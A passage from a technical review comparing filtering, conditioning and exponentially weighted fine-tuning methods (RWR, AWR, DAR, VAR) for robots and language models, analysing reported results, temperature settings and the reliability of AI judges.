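| HalfCheetah | Hard | 96.0 | 97.0 | 96.1 | 93.3 |
| Pen-Cloned | Soft | 56.9 | 76.2 | 56.3 | 56.4 |
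| Pen-Cloned | Hard | 72.1 | 65.4 | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| AntMaze-Large | Soft | 48.3 | 71.0 | 65.0 | 45.0 |
| AntMaze-Large | Hard | 17.5 | 30.0 | 40.0 | 32.5 |

Hopper and HalfCheetah are locomotion tasks whose recorded data densely covers the useful states. On Hopper, soft and hard weights scored within 2.2 points of each other at the same temperature. On HalfCheetah, hard weights led by 5 to 9 points, more than the paper's "marginally higher" suggests. With plenty of good data, dropping the bad actions did no harm and sometimes helped.

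On Hopper, the temperature mattered more than the cutoff. Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 reduced the score by 12.8 points with soft weights and 11.0 with hard ones. The advantage is measured in units of the critics' disagreement, so an action one unit better than another gets 2.7 times its weight at β = 1 and 22,000 times at β = 0.1. On Pen-Cloned, where a robotic hand manipulates a pen, soft weights beat hard ones only at β = 0.3, where they scored far higher than at other temperatures. Hard weights were less sensitive to temperature. The ablation gives no error margins, and a single peak among four settings is weak evidence that soft weights suit this task.

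In AntMaze-Large, by contrast, soft weights scored higher than hard ones at every temperature, by 12.5 to 41 points. In this task, a four-legged robot has to cross a maze and gets a reward only at the goal. Zhao and colleagues attribute the result to "stitching". One recorded path might lead from the start to a junction and another from the junction to the goal, so the policy has to join them. The connecting steps may have advantages close to zero, so a small error by the critics can make a hard filter remove them. This explanation is plausible, but the ablation doesn't show which steps the filter removed. Even the soft setting with equal weights scored 45.0, above every hard setting, so much of the benefit seems to come from keeping the low-advantage steps at all.

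Exponential weights alone don't guarantee a good score. Kang and colleagues tested an improved version of CRR and another algorithm, implicit Q-learning, on two large mazes. Both use exponential weights, but CRR scored 0 on each maze, while implicit Q-learning scored 47.3 and 45.9. The algorithms also differ in how they train their critics, and implicit Q-learning does so without evaluating actions outside the recorded data.

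Zhao and colleagues also show how much the critics matter. Their method normally subtracts half of the critics' disagreement from their average value estimate, which penalises actions whose value is uncertain. Without this penalty, the score fell from 101.9 to 55.2 on Hopper and from 76.2 to 39.2 on Pen-Cloned. Switching between soft and hard weights had a much smaller effect on both tasks. On AntMaze-Large, removing the penalty lowered the score from 71.0 to 55.0, a smaller effect than that of the cutoff. The method also uses the critics at run time to decide whether to apply a correction, so these drops aren't due to the training weights alone.

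### From robot actions to whole responses

Image generation is closer to scoring a complete response, because the whole image can count as a single action. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Black, Janner and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on its own images over repeated rounds of sampling and training. They compared exponential weights with a fixed threshold on three rewards: small file size, large file size, and predicted attractiveness to viewers. They found that the two performed about equally well and preferred the threshold because it is simpler and needs fewer resources.

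This result suggests that filtering loses little when the model can keep producing new samples. The experiment did not test resistance to a judge's errors, because it measured success by the same reward it trained on, and file size can be measured without error. Diffusion training also uses only an approximation to the log-probability of an image, whereas a language model can compute the log-probability of a response exactly.

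Filtering can also leave a language model with little training data. If a filter keeps 3% of 10,000 scored responses, the model trains on 300. A developer can often sample more, but getting 1,000 accepted responses would take about 33,000 attempts, each of which needs a score. The shortage is probably less damaging than it was for CRR's humanoids, because a language model can already write before fine-tuning, while the humanoid policies had to learn to control a body from the recordings alone.

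A strict filter can also remove whole situations from the training data. A robot rarely returns to exactly the same state, so dropping the action recorded there usually drops the state as well. Similarly, a fixed cutoff for text can drop every response to a difficult prompt. Setting the cutoff at each prompt's average score prevents this unless all the prompt's scores are equal.

Stitching mostly doesn't carry over to cases where a judge scores a complete response to a single prompt. No later response continues from where that one stopped, so a poor response can't lead to a good one. Keeping poor responses may still add variety or protect against mistaken low scores, but the AntMaze result isn't evidence for either benefit. That result is more relevant to a model that works through many steps, such as running a search, reading the results and then correcting a program, if the developer scores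 and weights each step separately. A search that finds nothing useful may have a low advantage and still lead to the state from which a recorded success began.

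## Filtering, weighting and conditioning compared in language models

Two 2023 papers compared filtering, weighting and conditioning on language models. In both, conditioning did best overall and reward-weighted regression (RWR) did badly. But both papers used temperatures that were high for the spread of their scores, so RWR gave good and bad text similar weights. Neither paper fairly tests weighting at a temperature suited to the scores.

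### Six objectives and three scorers

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained small models from scratch. Each had 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and trained on 3.32 billion tokens of web text or Python code. The researchers chose three kinds of undesirable text that a program can detect:

| Task | Scorer | Score of a segment |
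|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Detoxify, a classifier of offensive comments | minus the probability that the segment is toxic |
| Personal data | Scrubadub, which looks for names, e-mail addresses, phone numbers and so on | minus the number of items per character |
| Python style | pycodestyle, which checks code against the PEP8 style guide | minus the number of violations per character |

A segment is a sentence of prose or a line of code. If a forum post contains nine civil sentences and one insult, plain training teaches the model to imitate all ten. Filtering keeps or drops the whole post based on the average of the ten scores. RWR weights each sentence separately, so it can give the insult less weight without reducing the weight of the other nine.

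In advantage-weighted regression (AWR), an extra output layer on the same network predicts the expected score at every token. After an insulting word, a good prediction will already be low, so the remaining tokens have an advantage close to zero and a weight close to 1. AWR therefore mainly lowers the weight of the tokens that turn a harmless sentence into an insult, which seems appropriate.

The fifth objective, unlikelihood training, trains the model to imitate segments that score above a threshold and to assign lower probability to each token in segments below it. It is the only one of the six objectives that directly penalizes low-scoring text.

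The sixth is conditioning. Korbak and colleagues added two control tokens, "good" and "bad", to the vocabulary and placed one of them before each segment according to its score. In the forum post, nine sentences would follow the good token and the insult would follow the bad one. The model trains on the whole sequence with the ordinary loss, so it learns both what insults look like and that they follow the bad token. To generate text, the researchers start with the good token and prevent the model from producing the bad one.

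Marking segments worked substantially better than the usual practice of marking whole documents. Leaving 1% of segments unmarked slightly improved general ability, perhaps because the text used to test that ability has no control tokens. The toxicity threshold was very strict. A sentence counted as good only if Detoxify gave it a probability of toxicity of at most 0.056%. On the other two tasks, a good segment had to contain no personal data and no style violations, respectively.

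### Results of the 2023 pretraining runs

Korbak and colleagues sampled 4,096 texts from each finished model and scored them with the same program that scored the training data. The plain model's average toxicity score was 0.0141 and the conditioned model's was 0.0011, about a thirteenth as high. To measure general ability, they estimated each model's KL divergence from GPT-3 (or from Codex, a related model for code), assuming that a small model closer to a much stronger one is more capable.

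Conditioning gave the best combination of the two measures on toxicity, and on the other two tasks no other method beat it on both measures. Filtering was the best or second-best method at reducing undesirable text on every task, and it beat conditioning on Python style. But it also reduced ability the most on personal data and Python style. The loss on personal data makes sense, because the filter's cutoff was about one item per 3,500 characters and Scrubadub counts people's names as items, so the filter would have removed a lot of ordinary writing about people.

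RWR and AWR reduced undesirable text only slightly, and the models trained with them lost a significant amount of ability. Unlikelihood training worked well on toxicity but only slightly on personal data and Python style. Its penalty on bad tokens had a coefficient of 0.01 for Python style, compared with 1 for the other two tasks. The smaller coefficient may explain the weak result on Python style, but not the one on personal data.

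The researchers also used InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, to search for prompts that would provoke bad text. Over ten rounds, it wrote new prompts using the most successful earlier ones as examples. Conditioning and filtering generally resisted these prompts best, but unlikelihood training was the most robust method on toxicity and the least robust on personal data. For every method that used feedback, the prompts were still becoming more effective after ten rounds.

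The ranking was different on HumanEval, a set of programming problems with automatic tests, where filtering, AWR and RWR all matched or beat conditioning. Only filtering matched plain training, and only when a model had 100 attempts at each problem. So filtering lost the most ability on the Python task when measured by divergence from Codex, but none when measured by the number of problems solved in 100 attempts. The paper warns that the divergence measure favours models trained in the same way as GPT-3. I would trust the test results more, although few people would choose a model of this size for programming.

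Because Detoxify scored both the training data and the finished models, the experiment can't show how its mistakes affect each method. If Detoxify misses a polite-sounding insult, models trained with any of these methods will reproduce it and still score well.

Korbak and colleagues also used the methods to fine-tune a plain model that had already trained on 50% or 90% of the data. Fine-tuning did worse than conditioning from the start. On personal data, where lower is better, the average score was 0.0013 for conditioning from the start, 0.0018 for the best fine-tuning on the second half of the tokens, and 0.0023 for fine-tuning on only the last tenth. Introducing new control tokens during fine-tuning made both toxicity and ability worse at first, because the model had never encountered them. This lasted for about 100 million tokens, more text than many fine-tuning datasets contain.

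### How little the weights varied

According to the paper's appendix, the RWR temperature was 1 for toxicity and 10 for personal data and Python style. The AWR temperature was 1 for toxicity and Python style and 0.1 for personal data. The next table uses invented examples to show how these settings weight a typical bad segment. Each weight is relative to that of a clean segment (for AWR, one with the same expected score).

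| Bad segment | Score | RWR weight | AWR weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence with a 50% probability of toxicity | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Two names in 100 characters | −0.02 | 0.998 | 0.82 |
| One style violation in 40 characters | −0.025 | 0.998 | 0.98 |

On personal data and Python style, RWR was almost the same as plain training. Weighting reduced the loss on a sentence containing two names by only 0.2%. Cutting that sentence's weight to a tenth would require a β of about 0.009, roughly a thousandth of the value used.

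Korbak and colleagues did use temperatures on that scale elsewhere in the same paper. They sampled earlier prompts to show to InstructGPT, with probability proportional to exp(score/β), and set β to 0.1 for toxicity and 0.001 for the other two tasks. For personal data, the β they used for RWR was 10,000 times as large.

The toxicity setting is less extreme, but there is still a limit to what it could achieve. Take the plain model's average of 0.0141 as the average for the text it imitates. Exponential weights lower an average fastest when the scores are as far apart as possible, so the best case for RWR is that 1.41% of sentences have a toxicity of exactly 1 and the rest have exactly 0. With β = 1, each toxic sentence has a weight of 0.37, and their share after perfect training is

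$$\frac{0.0141 \times 0.37}{0.9859 + 0.0141 \times 0.37} \approx 0.0052$$

That is almost five times the 0.0011 that conditioning reached. Matching conditioning would require a β of 0.39 or lower, even in this best case. The calculation treats sentences separately, and the fall could be somewhat larger in a longer text because one toxic sentence makes another more likely. The effective sample size here is over 99% of the data, whereas a filter at the median keeps half of it.

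There is also some doubt about whether β was 1. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes the experiment, repeats that value. But the settings published with one of the released models, Hugging Face's *keen clarke*, have β = 10, and the project's documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), lists *keen clarke* as the RWR model for toxicity. If 10 is right, no sentence had a weight below 0.90, and the average would have fallen at best from 0.0141 to 0.0128. For Python style, a settings file on Hugging Face matches the paper's β = 10.

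Korbak's thesis treats training on preferences as Bayesian inference, with the original model as the prior and the preferences as evidence. In those terms, exp(score/β) is the strength of the evidence that a segment is acceptable. A β of 10 makes the evidence from two leaked names so weak that it should barely shift the model from the prior. The good and bad tokens avoid this problem because they are assigned by a threshold, which ignores the scale of the scores. A sentence with a toxicity of 0.1% gets the bad token, while RWR at β = 1 gives it a weight of 0.999.

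Korbak and colleagues chose β by trying several configurations and keeping the one with the best combination of scores and divergence from GPT-3. This is weak evidence against the idea that RWR would have done much better with a lower β. But the appendix gives only the chosen values, and its one ablation varies the threshold for filtering and conditioning, so it is unclear whether they tried a β anywhere near 0.01.

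A low β would have been fairly safe on these tasks because no score can exceed zero, whereas the danger in the eight-revision example came from one answer that scored far above the rest. On two of the tasks, every clean segment scores exactly zero. As β falls, the clean segments keep a weight of 1 and the weights of the others shrink towards zero, so RWR becomes a filter on sentences instead of documents. If the scorer misses an insult, that insult gets no more than the weight of a clean sentence.

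### The unexplained loss of ability

RWR hardly reduced undesirable text because its weights were nearly equal. This doesn't explain why the model became less capable, since training with nearly equal weights is almost the same as plain training and should give almost the same model.

Batch size is a likely cause of RWR and AWR's poor results on toxicity. They used batches of 1,024 there, compared with 64 for all the other methods, and because the number of training tokens was fixed, they made only a sixteenth as many updates. On personal data, every method used batches of 64. The table gives average scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, after further training on each test.

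| Method | Toxicity models | Personal-data models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditioning | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| AWR | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| RWR | 58.2 | 70.1 |

A network with random initial parameters scored 53.4, so the RWR model for toxicity had learned very little from its pretraining. With the normal batch size, AWR slightly beat plain training and RWR was 2 points behind it, with a standard deviation of 2.3 across repeated runs. This pattern fits a shortage of updates much better than harm from the weights. AWR's learning rate on toxicity was also twice RWR's, which would have made up for some of the missing updates.

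It isn't clear why the researchers chose such large batches. They selected batch sizes by training loss, and with weights this close to 1, one would expect the same batch size to suit both RWR and plain training. Batch size also can't be the whole explanation, because Korbak and colleagues report that RWR and AWR lost ability on the other two tasks too, where RWR used the same batch size as plain training. For AWR, part of the reason may be that its network also had to predict scores. On Python style, that prediction had a coefficient of 0.95 in the loss, while language modelling had only 0.05.

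### An 8-billion-parameter assistant

Hu and colleagues at NVIDIA compared the methods on a model that was already trained and 65 times larger. They first fine-tuned it on instructions and responses with ordinary supervised learning. Then they collected about 100,000 samples, scored them with a reward model, and continued training with each method. They standardised the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Filtering kept the samples that scored above 0, and RWR used β = 5.

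For comparison, they trained the model with PPO, which was standard for chat assistants at the time. GPT-4 then graded the answers to 160 prompts on a scale of 1 to 10. The last column gives the training time in hours on one A100 GPU.

| Method | Vicuna prompts | MT-Bench prompts | Average | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (starting model) | 6.62 | 6.29 | 6.45 | – |
| Filtering | 6.33 | 5.78 | 6.05 | 27.5 |
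| RWR | 5.93 | 5.31 | 5.62 | 64 |
| Conditioning | 7.65 | 6.47 | 7.06 | 65 |
| PPO | 7.42 | 6.62 | 7.02 | 730 |

Conditioning matched PPO with about 9% of the compute. By GPT-4's grades, filtering and RWR left the model worse than it started. Human raters also found conditioning and PPO about equally good and put RWR last, but they ranked filtering above the starting model. Filtering also came out ahead of the starting model when Hu and colleagues converted GPT-4's grades into ranks. Its answers must therefore have tended to beat the starting model's by small margins and lose by larger ones.

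The weights were again close together. Most of the standardised scores lay between −2.5 and 2.5, which at β = 5 gives weights between 0.61 and 1.65. If the scores were roughly normal, the effective sample size was 96% of the data, and samples with below-average scores made up 42% of the total weight, compared with 50% in plain training and 0% under the filter. The weighted average score was only 0.2 standard deviations above the mean, while the filter's was 0.8. With these settings, RWR could hardly have separated good samples from bad ones, though this is an inference, as Hu and colleagues don't discuss the weights or report any other temperature.

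Weak selection alone would leave RWR close to plain training on the same 100,000 samples. That could easily produce a worse model than the starting one, because only some of the samples came from the instruction data. Others came from the pairs used to train the reward model, and people had rejected one response in each pair. If the rejected responses were included, RWR trained the model to imitate them with nearly full weight. Conditioning attached a low score to the same responses, so the model could learn from them without reproducing them when asked for a 5.0. An unweighted run on the same samples would have tested this explanation, but the paper doesn't include one.

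### Short answers and a generous grader

One published example is the question of whether society should put job creation or technological progress first. The RWR model's entire answer was "Technological progress". The starting model and the filtered model wrote one or two sentences, the conditioned model wrote a paragraph, and PPO produced a numbered list of considerations. GPT-4 gave the RWR answer a 4 and the conditioned model's answer an 8.5. Some of the instruction data came from collections such as Flan, where many correct responses are a few words long, so training on them at full weight may well have made the RWR model terse.

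Length could also explain part of conditioning's lead. GPT-4 was told to ignore length, but also to assess the level of detail. All five answers appeared in one prompt, and the published template puts the conditioned model's answer first. Language models used as graders can be sensitive to position, although the human ranking suggests that this didn't decide the result.

The human raters considered only richness, clarity and friendliness, and nobody checked whether the answers were true. When asked how many text messages people send worldwide in a minute, the conditioned model answered about 200 million and credited the figure to a report by the International Telecommunication Union. PPO cited 70 billion a day, or about 49 million a minute, so at least one of the figures is badly wrong. GPT-4 gave the conditioned model a 9, partly for relying on the report, and gave PPO a 7 because it never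 arrived at an answer. A reward model that scored answers the same way would give its highest scores to confident detail, and conditioning on a high score would then encourage that kind of detail. The comparison therefore shows that conditioning was good at producing answers the graders liked, which may not be the same as good answers.

### Setting the temperature from the scores

When scores are standardised, the temperature β can easily be matched to a filter by effective sample size. If the scores are also normally distributed, the effective sample size is a fraction exp(−1/β²) of the data, so β = 1.2 would match a filter that keeps half the samples. The weighted average score would then be 0.83 standard deviations above the mean, about the same as the average score of the samples the filter keeps. Hu and colleagues would have had to divide their β by four to compare exponential weighting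 and filtering evenly.

A sweep over temperatures is better than any formula, because the best value also depends on how reliable the scores are. In *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training*, RWR beat filtering for an image generator, so weighting can work in other settings. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) includes a sweep for a related problem, weighting the preference pairs used to train reward models for different countries. Average accuracy peaked at 63.84% with β = 1.10 and was slightly lower at 0.80 and below and at 2.00 and above. But accuracy on country-specific preferences rose from 18.57% at β = 0.25 to 37.91% at β = 4, the highest value tested, so the best β depended on the measure.

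*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) does not set β directly. The developer sets the largest weight that any token in a response may have, and the algorithm searches for a temperature β that keeps the weights within that limit. It starts at 1, doubles β until the largest weight is within the limit, and then narrows the value by bisection. This protects against weights that are too uneven. It would not have helped with scores like those for personal data, because the search never goes below 1, and at β = 1 a sentence with two names in 100 characters still has 98% of a clean sentence's weight.

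Normalising the weights doesn't make them independent of the temperature or the scale of the scores. *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities in SLMs with Reward Guided Dataset Distillation* (2025) makes the weights of the answers to each prompt sum to 1. This gives every prompt the same total weight, but the ratio between two answers' weights still depends on the gap in their scores divided by the temperature.

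### Text that the model did not write

Korbak and colleagues used text from the internet, and Hu and colleagues used responses written by people or by other models. Neither experiment used samples from the model being trained, so the results may not apply to training a model on its own scored revisions.

Conditioning's main advantage over filtering in the first experiment was that the model could learn English or Python from bad text as well as good. A model trained from scratch needs as much text as possible. A pretrained model that has just generated eight revisions can already write in the language they use, so filtering out four of them loses less.

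Nearly equal weights would also do less damage. Suppose a model answers prompts at random from its own distribution and then trains on those answers with equal weights. The answers pull its probabilities in different directions, and on average the pulls cancel, because the model is already the best fit to its own output:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = 0$$

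RWR with a very high β would therefore leave such a model roughly unchanged, at least at the start of training. On text written by someone else, the updates from individual examples don't cancel, and they move the model towards whoever wrote the text, including people who gave two-word answers. Revisions written in response to a critique fall between these cases, since the model wrote them, but not from the question alone. Equal weights would still teach the model to answer more like its revisions, whether or not each one was an improvement.

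## Weighted fine-tuning on scores from AI judges and reward models

The 2023 comparisons trained models on text they hadn't generated, at temperatures that gave all samples similar weights. He, Zhao and colleagues changed both in *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025). Their method, DAR, trains a model on its own newly generated answers, weighted by scores from a language model. But its temperature is so low that the weights are close to a threshold filter's, so DAR provides little evidence about graded weights.

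### One training step

He et al. trained Qwen2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts and to give helpful or harmless answers. The judge was Qwen2-72B-Instruct, a larger model from the same family.

At each step, the current model writes four answers to a prompt. The judge scores each answer separately from 1 to 10, using a description of what makes an answer good. The average of the four scores serves as the baseline V(x), so DAR needs no separate network to predict it. DAR then divides the advantages by their standard deviation across the batch to get the standardised advantage Ã.

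AWR limits how far the new model moves from the sampling policy, which here is the current model π_t. DAR adds a second penalty for moving away from π_ref, a copy of the model saved before training. Let a be the strength of the penalty tied to π_ref, b the strength of the one tied to π_t, and β their sum. A derivation like AWR's then gives the weight

$$w = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{a/\beta} e^{\tilde A/\beta} = \exp\!\left(\frac{\tilde A - a\log\frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}}{\beta}\right)$$

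The second form subtracts the new penalty from the advantage, and the penalty grows with how much training has raised the answer's probability. He et al. set β to 0.05 and a to 0.005, so an answer that has become e²⁰ times as likely since the start of training loses 0.1 standard deviations from its advantage. DAR caps the resulting weight at 20 and multiplies the answer's loss by it. After four updates, the model writes new answers.

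Repeated rounds of AWR eventually converge on the highest-scoring answer, but the deduction in DAR changes this. If the advantages stay fixed, the model fits perfectly and no weight reaches the cap, DAR converges on a policy proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(Ã/a), so its long-run temperature is a. Setting a to 0.005 hardly limits how far the policy moves from π_ref, since one standard deviation of advantage multiplies an answer's odds by e²⁰⁰. When He and colleagues raised a's share of β from 10% towards 80%, answers became shorter and win rates fell.

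### Weights that act like a filter

DAR uses the same temperature (0.05) and weight cap (20) that Peng and colleagues used for AWR. In their experiments, weights seem to have reached the cap only occasionally. In DAR, however, the advantages have a standard deviation of 1, so an answer's weight reaches the cap when the answer is only 0.15 standard deviations above average (ignoring the deduction).

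If the advantages are roughly normal, 44% of the answers get the full weight of 20, and they account for 96% of the total weight. The effective sample size is 47% of the data, compared with 50% for a filter that keeps every answer above its prompt's average.

Whole-number marks make the weights even closer to binary. Suppose the advantages in a batch have a standard deviation of one mark, and the judge gives four answers marks of 6, 7, 8 and 9. The answers marked 8 and 9 each get a weight of 20, the 7 gets 0.00005, and the 6 gets practically zero. If all four answers get the same mark, each has a weight of 1, so the model still learns a little from them.

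This protects against a judge that exaggerates differences, because a 9 counts no more than an 8, but not against one that ranks answers wrongly. With marks of 6, 7, 7 and 9, the last answer gets 99.9% of the weight on that prompt, even if it is the confident mistake about the metal railing.

He and colleagues varied the temperature β on the helpfulness task. The best value was 0.05, with 0.01 and 0.03 close behind and 0.1 somewhat worse. The small differences are unsurprising because, at all four values, an answer's weight reaches the cap by the time its score is 0.3 standard deviations above the average. Truly graded weights would need a β nearer 1, which they didn't test. A cap of 20 worked better than higher or lower ones.

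Another ablation used only one answer per prompt. This leaves no prompt average to subtract, so He and colleagues describe the method as reward-weighted, and it still did almost as well. This judge marks every answer on the same described scale, so a baseline may matter less here than with a reward model, whose scores have an arbitrary level on each prompt.

### DAR's results

The table shows how often GPT-4-Turbo preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's, as a percentage of comparisons. Online DPO trains on pairs of fresh answers that the judge compares directly. RLOO is a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's score with the average score of the other answers. Best-of-4 fine-tuning trains only on the highest-scoring of four answers.

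| Method | Feedback | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Summary length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Human choices | 67.2 | 81.3 | 77.9 | 160 |
| Online DPO | AI choices | 78.5 | 89.8 | 83.6 | 207 |
| RLOO | AI marks | 80.2 | 88.3 | 84.6 | 162 |
| Best-of-4 fine-tuning | AI marks | 98.1 | 88.3 | 84.4 | 409 |
| DAR | AI marks | 98.3 | 92.7 | 85.8 | 250 |

DAR came first on all three tasks, although its lead over best-of-4 on summaries is well within the margin of error. He et al. didn't include a threshold filter. Best-of-4 is the nearest equivalent, but it made one update per batch of answers where DAR made four, and it had no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Comparing DAR with a filter that kept answers scoring above their prompt's average, with the same penalty and number of updates, would have shown whether the exponential weighting adds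 anything. It probably adds little, because the weights are close to binary.

The figures also come from the best of 15 to 20 snapshots of each run, so they are open to the objection that Kang and colleagues raised about Critic Regularized Regression. GPT-4-Turbo may also have favoured longer summaries on the summarisation task. The two methods that scored about 98% wrote longer summaries than the rest, and best-of-4's summaries were two and a half times as long as RLOO's.

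In a second experiment, a reward model based on Llama 3.1 70B set the weights, and GPT-4 graded the results on MT-Bench's 80 conversations. The starting model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, scored 8.40, compared with 8.42 after best-of-4 fine-tuning, 8.50 after RLOO and 8.53 after DAR. The last two scores have error margins of about 0.07, so DAR and RLOO are indistinguishable.

### Marks or choices

He et al. designed DAR around scores because a binary choice between two answers doesn't show how much better one is. They first checked whether AI judges agree better with people when they give scores or when they make binary choices, using 1,000 pairs of answers per task from which a person had picked one. When a judge gave scores, the answer with the higher score counted as its choice. The table gives the percentage agreement for three of the ten judges.

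| Judge | Summaries, marks | Summaries, choices | Helpfulness, marks | Helpfulness, choices | Harmlessness, marks | Harmlessness, choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | 75.0 | 71.4 | 73.3 | 71.2 | 73.9 | 67.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79.3 | 72.8 | 74.3 | 68.1 | 81.6 | 60.3 |
| GPT-4 | 76.1 | 72.9 | 73.8 | 73.7 | 79.1 | 55.6 |

Marks agreed better with people in all 28 comparisons across the ten judges. However, He and colleagues don't explain how they counted pairs with equal marks. Leaving those pairs out would make the marks look better than they are, because a judge presumably gives equal marks when a pair is hard to rank.

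Part of the gap comes from the order of the answers. When judging summaries, Qwen2-72B agreed with people 85% of the time if the preferred summary came second and 58% if it came first. The figures for choices average the two orders, but individual verdicts are still biased. A developer could run the judge in both orders and discard pairs where the verdict changes, which would probably narrow the gap.

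Better agreement didn't clearly lead to better models. RLOO learned from scores and online DPO from pairwise choices, yet their win rates differed by at most two points on every task. DAR's larger lead must therefore come partly from its training method. The methods that used scores needed only a third to a fifth as many judgements. However, DAR discards most of the extra detail in the scores, because its cap gives nearly all above-average answers the same weight.

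### A loss that keeps the normaliser

The usual AWR loss omits the normaliser Z(x), so some prompts have more influence than others. *RLHF in an SFT Way* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces Variational Alignment with Re-weighting (VAR), which is meant to keep the normaliser.

VAR starts from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which maximises a reward model's score s minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. The optimal policy has the same form as AWR's target policy, with the reference model in place of the sampling policy. Du and colleagues fit a network to this optimum using answers drawn from the reference model, weighting each answer by exp(s/β)/Z(x).

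Estimating Z(x) properly takes many answers to each prompt. VAR instead reuses the answers to the other prompts in a small batch of size B:

$$\hat Z(x_i) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{s(x_i,\,y_j)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j\mid x_i)$$

With B = 8, the reward model scores all eight answers as replies to each of the eight prompts. For example, it might score an explanation of cold railings as a reply to a question about petrol tanks.

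Taken literally, this formula can cancel the reward. An answer is usually far more probable after its own prompt than after a different one. Suppose the reference model gives an answer a probability of e⁻⁵⁰ after its own prompt, and gives each of the other seven answers at most e⁻²⁰⁰ after that same prompt. Unless one of those seven scores about 150β higher, the first answer's term makes up almost the whole sum. Dividing exp(s/β) by that sum then leaves a weight of about 8e⁵⁰, whatever the score was. This is an inference from the published formula, and the code may scale the probabilities differently.

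The ablations don't rule the problem out. Du and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with batches of two, four and eight, and its average on four benchmarks was 67.5, 68.3 and 68.4. When they instead estimated Z(x) from eight of the reference model's answers to each prompt, the average was 68.3. So the way they estimated Z(x) made little difference, and the rewards may not have mattered much either. The training data had one answer per prompt, which GPT-4 had already rated the best of four, so the weights could only shift emphasis between prompts. They also mention plain fine-tuning on the same answers, but their benchmark table omits the result, which would have shown what the weights contributed.

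Du and colleagues compared VAR mainly with DPO, on ten Llama and Qwen models. In the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, they report an average gain of 7.16% over DPO but don't explain how they calculated it. Averaging the reward tables gives VAR a lead of 7.0 points when training starts from pretrained models and 5.7 points when it starts from fine-tuned ones. The largest model, which they trained at reduced precision, contributes a lot to these leads because DPO made it worse. Without that model, the leads are 6.2 and 3.9 points.

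They also compared VAR with GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares their scores. GRPO reached an average reward of 68.2 on Qwen2.5-3B, against 67.3 for VAR, and 60.3 on Llama 3.2 3B, against 61.5 for VAR. VAR was 4.1 times as fast per epoch on the first model and 5.1 times as fast on the second, excluding the time it spends computing reward scores before training. The Llama result is weak evidence about GRPO in general because that run was probably badly tuned. It started from a fine-tuned model, and DPO reached 69.0 from a fine-tuned version of the same model.

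Du and colleagues give no value for β and report no other temperatures. They didn't compare VAR with a threshold filter.

### Softmax weights within a group

Exponential weights that sum to 1 over the answers to one prompt are called softmax weights. *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities in SLMs with Reward Guided Dataset Distillation* uses them to train a small model on answers from a larger one, Qwen2.5-7B. The larger model wrote eight answers to each problem, and rules scored them for correctness, brevity and format. The method standardises the scores within each group and applies a softmax at a temperature of 0.5 to get the weights.

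Even after scores are standardised within the group, an outlier can get most of the weight. If seven answers tie and the eighth scores higher, the eighth gets 98.4% of the weight, whether it leads by a tenth of a point or by ten points. In the eight-revision example, the bad revision would get 96%. A judge's small, random preference among nearly identical answers can therefore have as much effect as a real difference. DAR is less prone to this because it divides by the spread of the whole batch, so small differences on one prompt stay small unless differences are small across the whole batch.

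The loss also has a penalty for wrong answers, −log(1 − p), where p is the average probability the small model gives to the answer's tokens. The penalty shrinks to zero as p does, so it avoids the runaway gradient that a negative weight causes in the usual loss.

The trained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, solved 91.5% of the school-level word problems in GSM8K, compared with 72.9% after fine-tuning on the best answer alone and 88.6% for its larger teacher model. On harder mathematics, it solved 22.8%, compared with 14.7% after fine-tuning on the best answer. It did worse on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge across many subjects, scoring 23.6% compared with 30.1%.

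No ablation isolates the effect of the weights. The weighted model was also trained on eight answers per problem instead of one, had the extra penalty and used about 4.6 times as much computing. The study didn't include an obvious threshold filter, training equally on all the correct answers, and it didn't vary the temperature. The penalty may have done harm. Except on the two school-level sets, the trained model followed the required format much less often, although the score rewarded following it. Wrong answers often use the right format, so a penalty on all their tokens also discourages that format.

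The temperature of a softmax affects how much each prompt matters, as *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) works out for scores of 1 (correct) and 0 (incorrect). If a fraction p of a large group is correct, the difference in weight between a correct and an incorrect answer, relative to the average weight, is

$$\frac{e^{1/\tau}-1}{1-p+p\,e^{1/\tau}}$$

where τ is the temperature. A large τ makes this nearly the same for every prompt. As τ approaches zero it approaches 1/p, so a prompt with few correct answers gets the strongest push. That seems desirable when a program checks the answers.

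Softmax weighting is riskier with an unreliable judge because it gives accepted answers more weight on hard prompts, where more of them are bad. The earlier judge accepts 90% of good answers and rejects 80% of bad ones. On a hard prompt where 10% of answers are good, two thirds of the answers it accepts are bad, compared with only about 2% on an easy prompt where 90% are good. At τ = 0.5, softmax weighting gives each accepted answer 2.3 times as much weight on the hard prompt as on the easy one.

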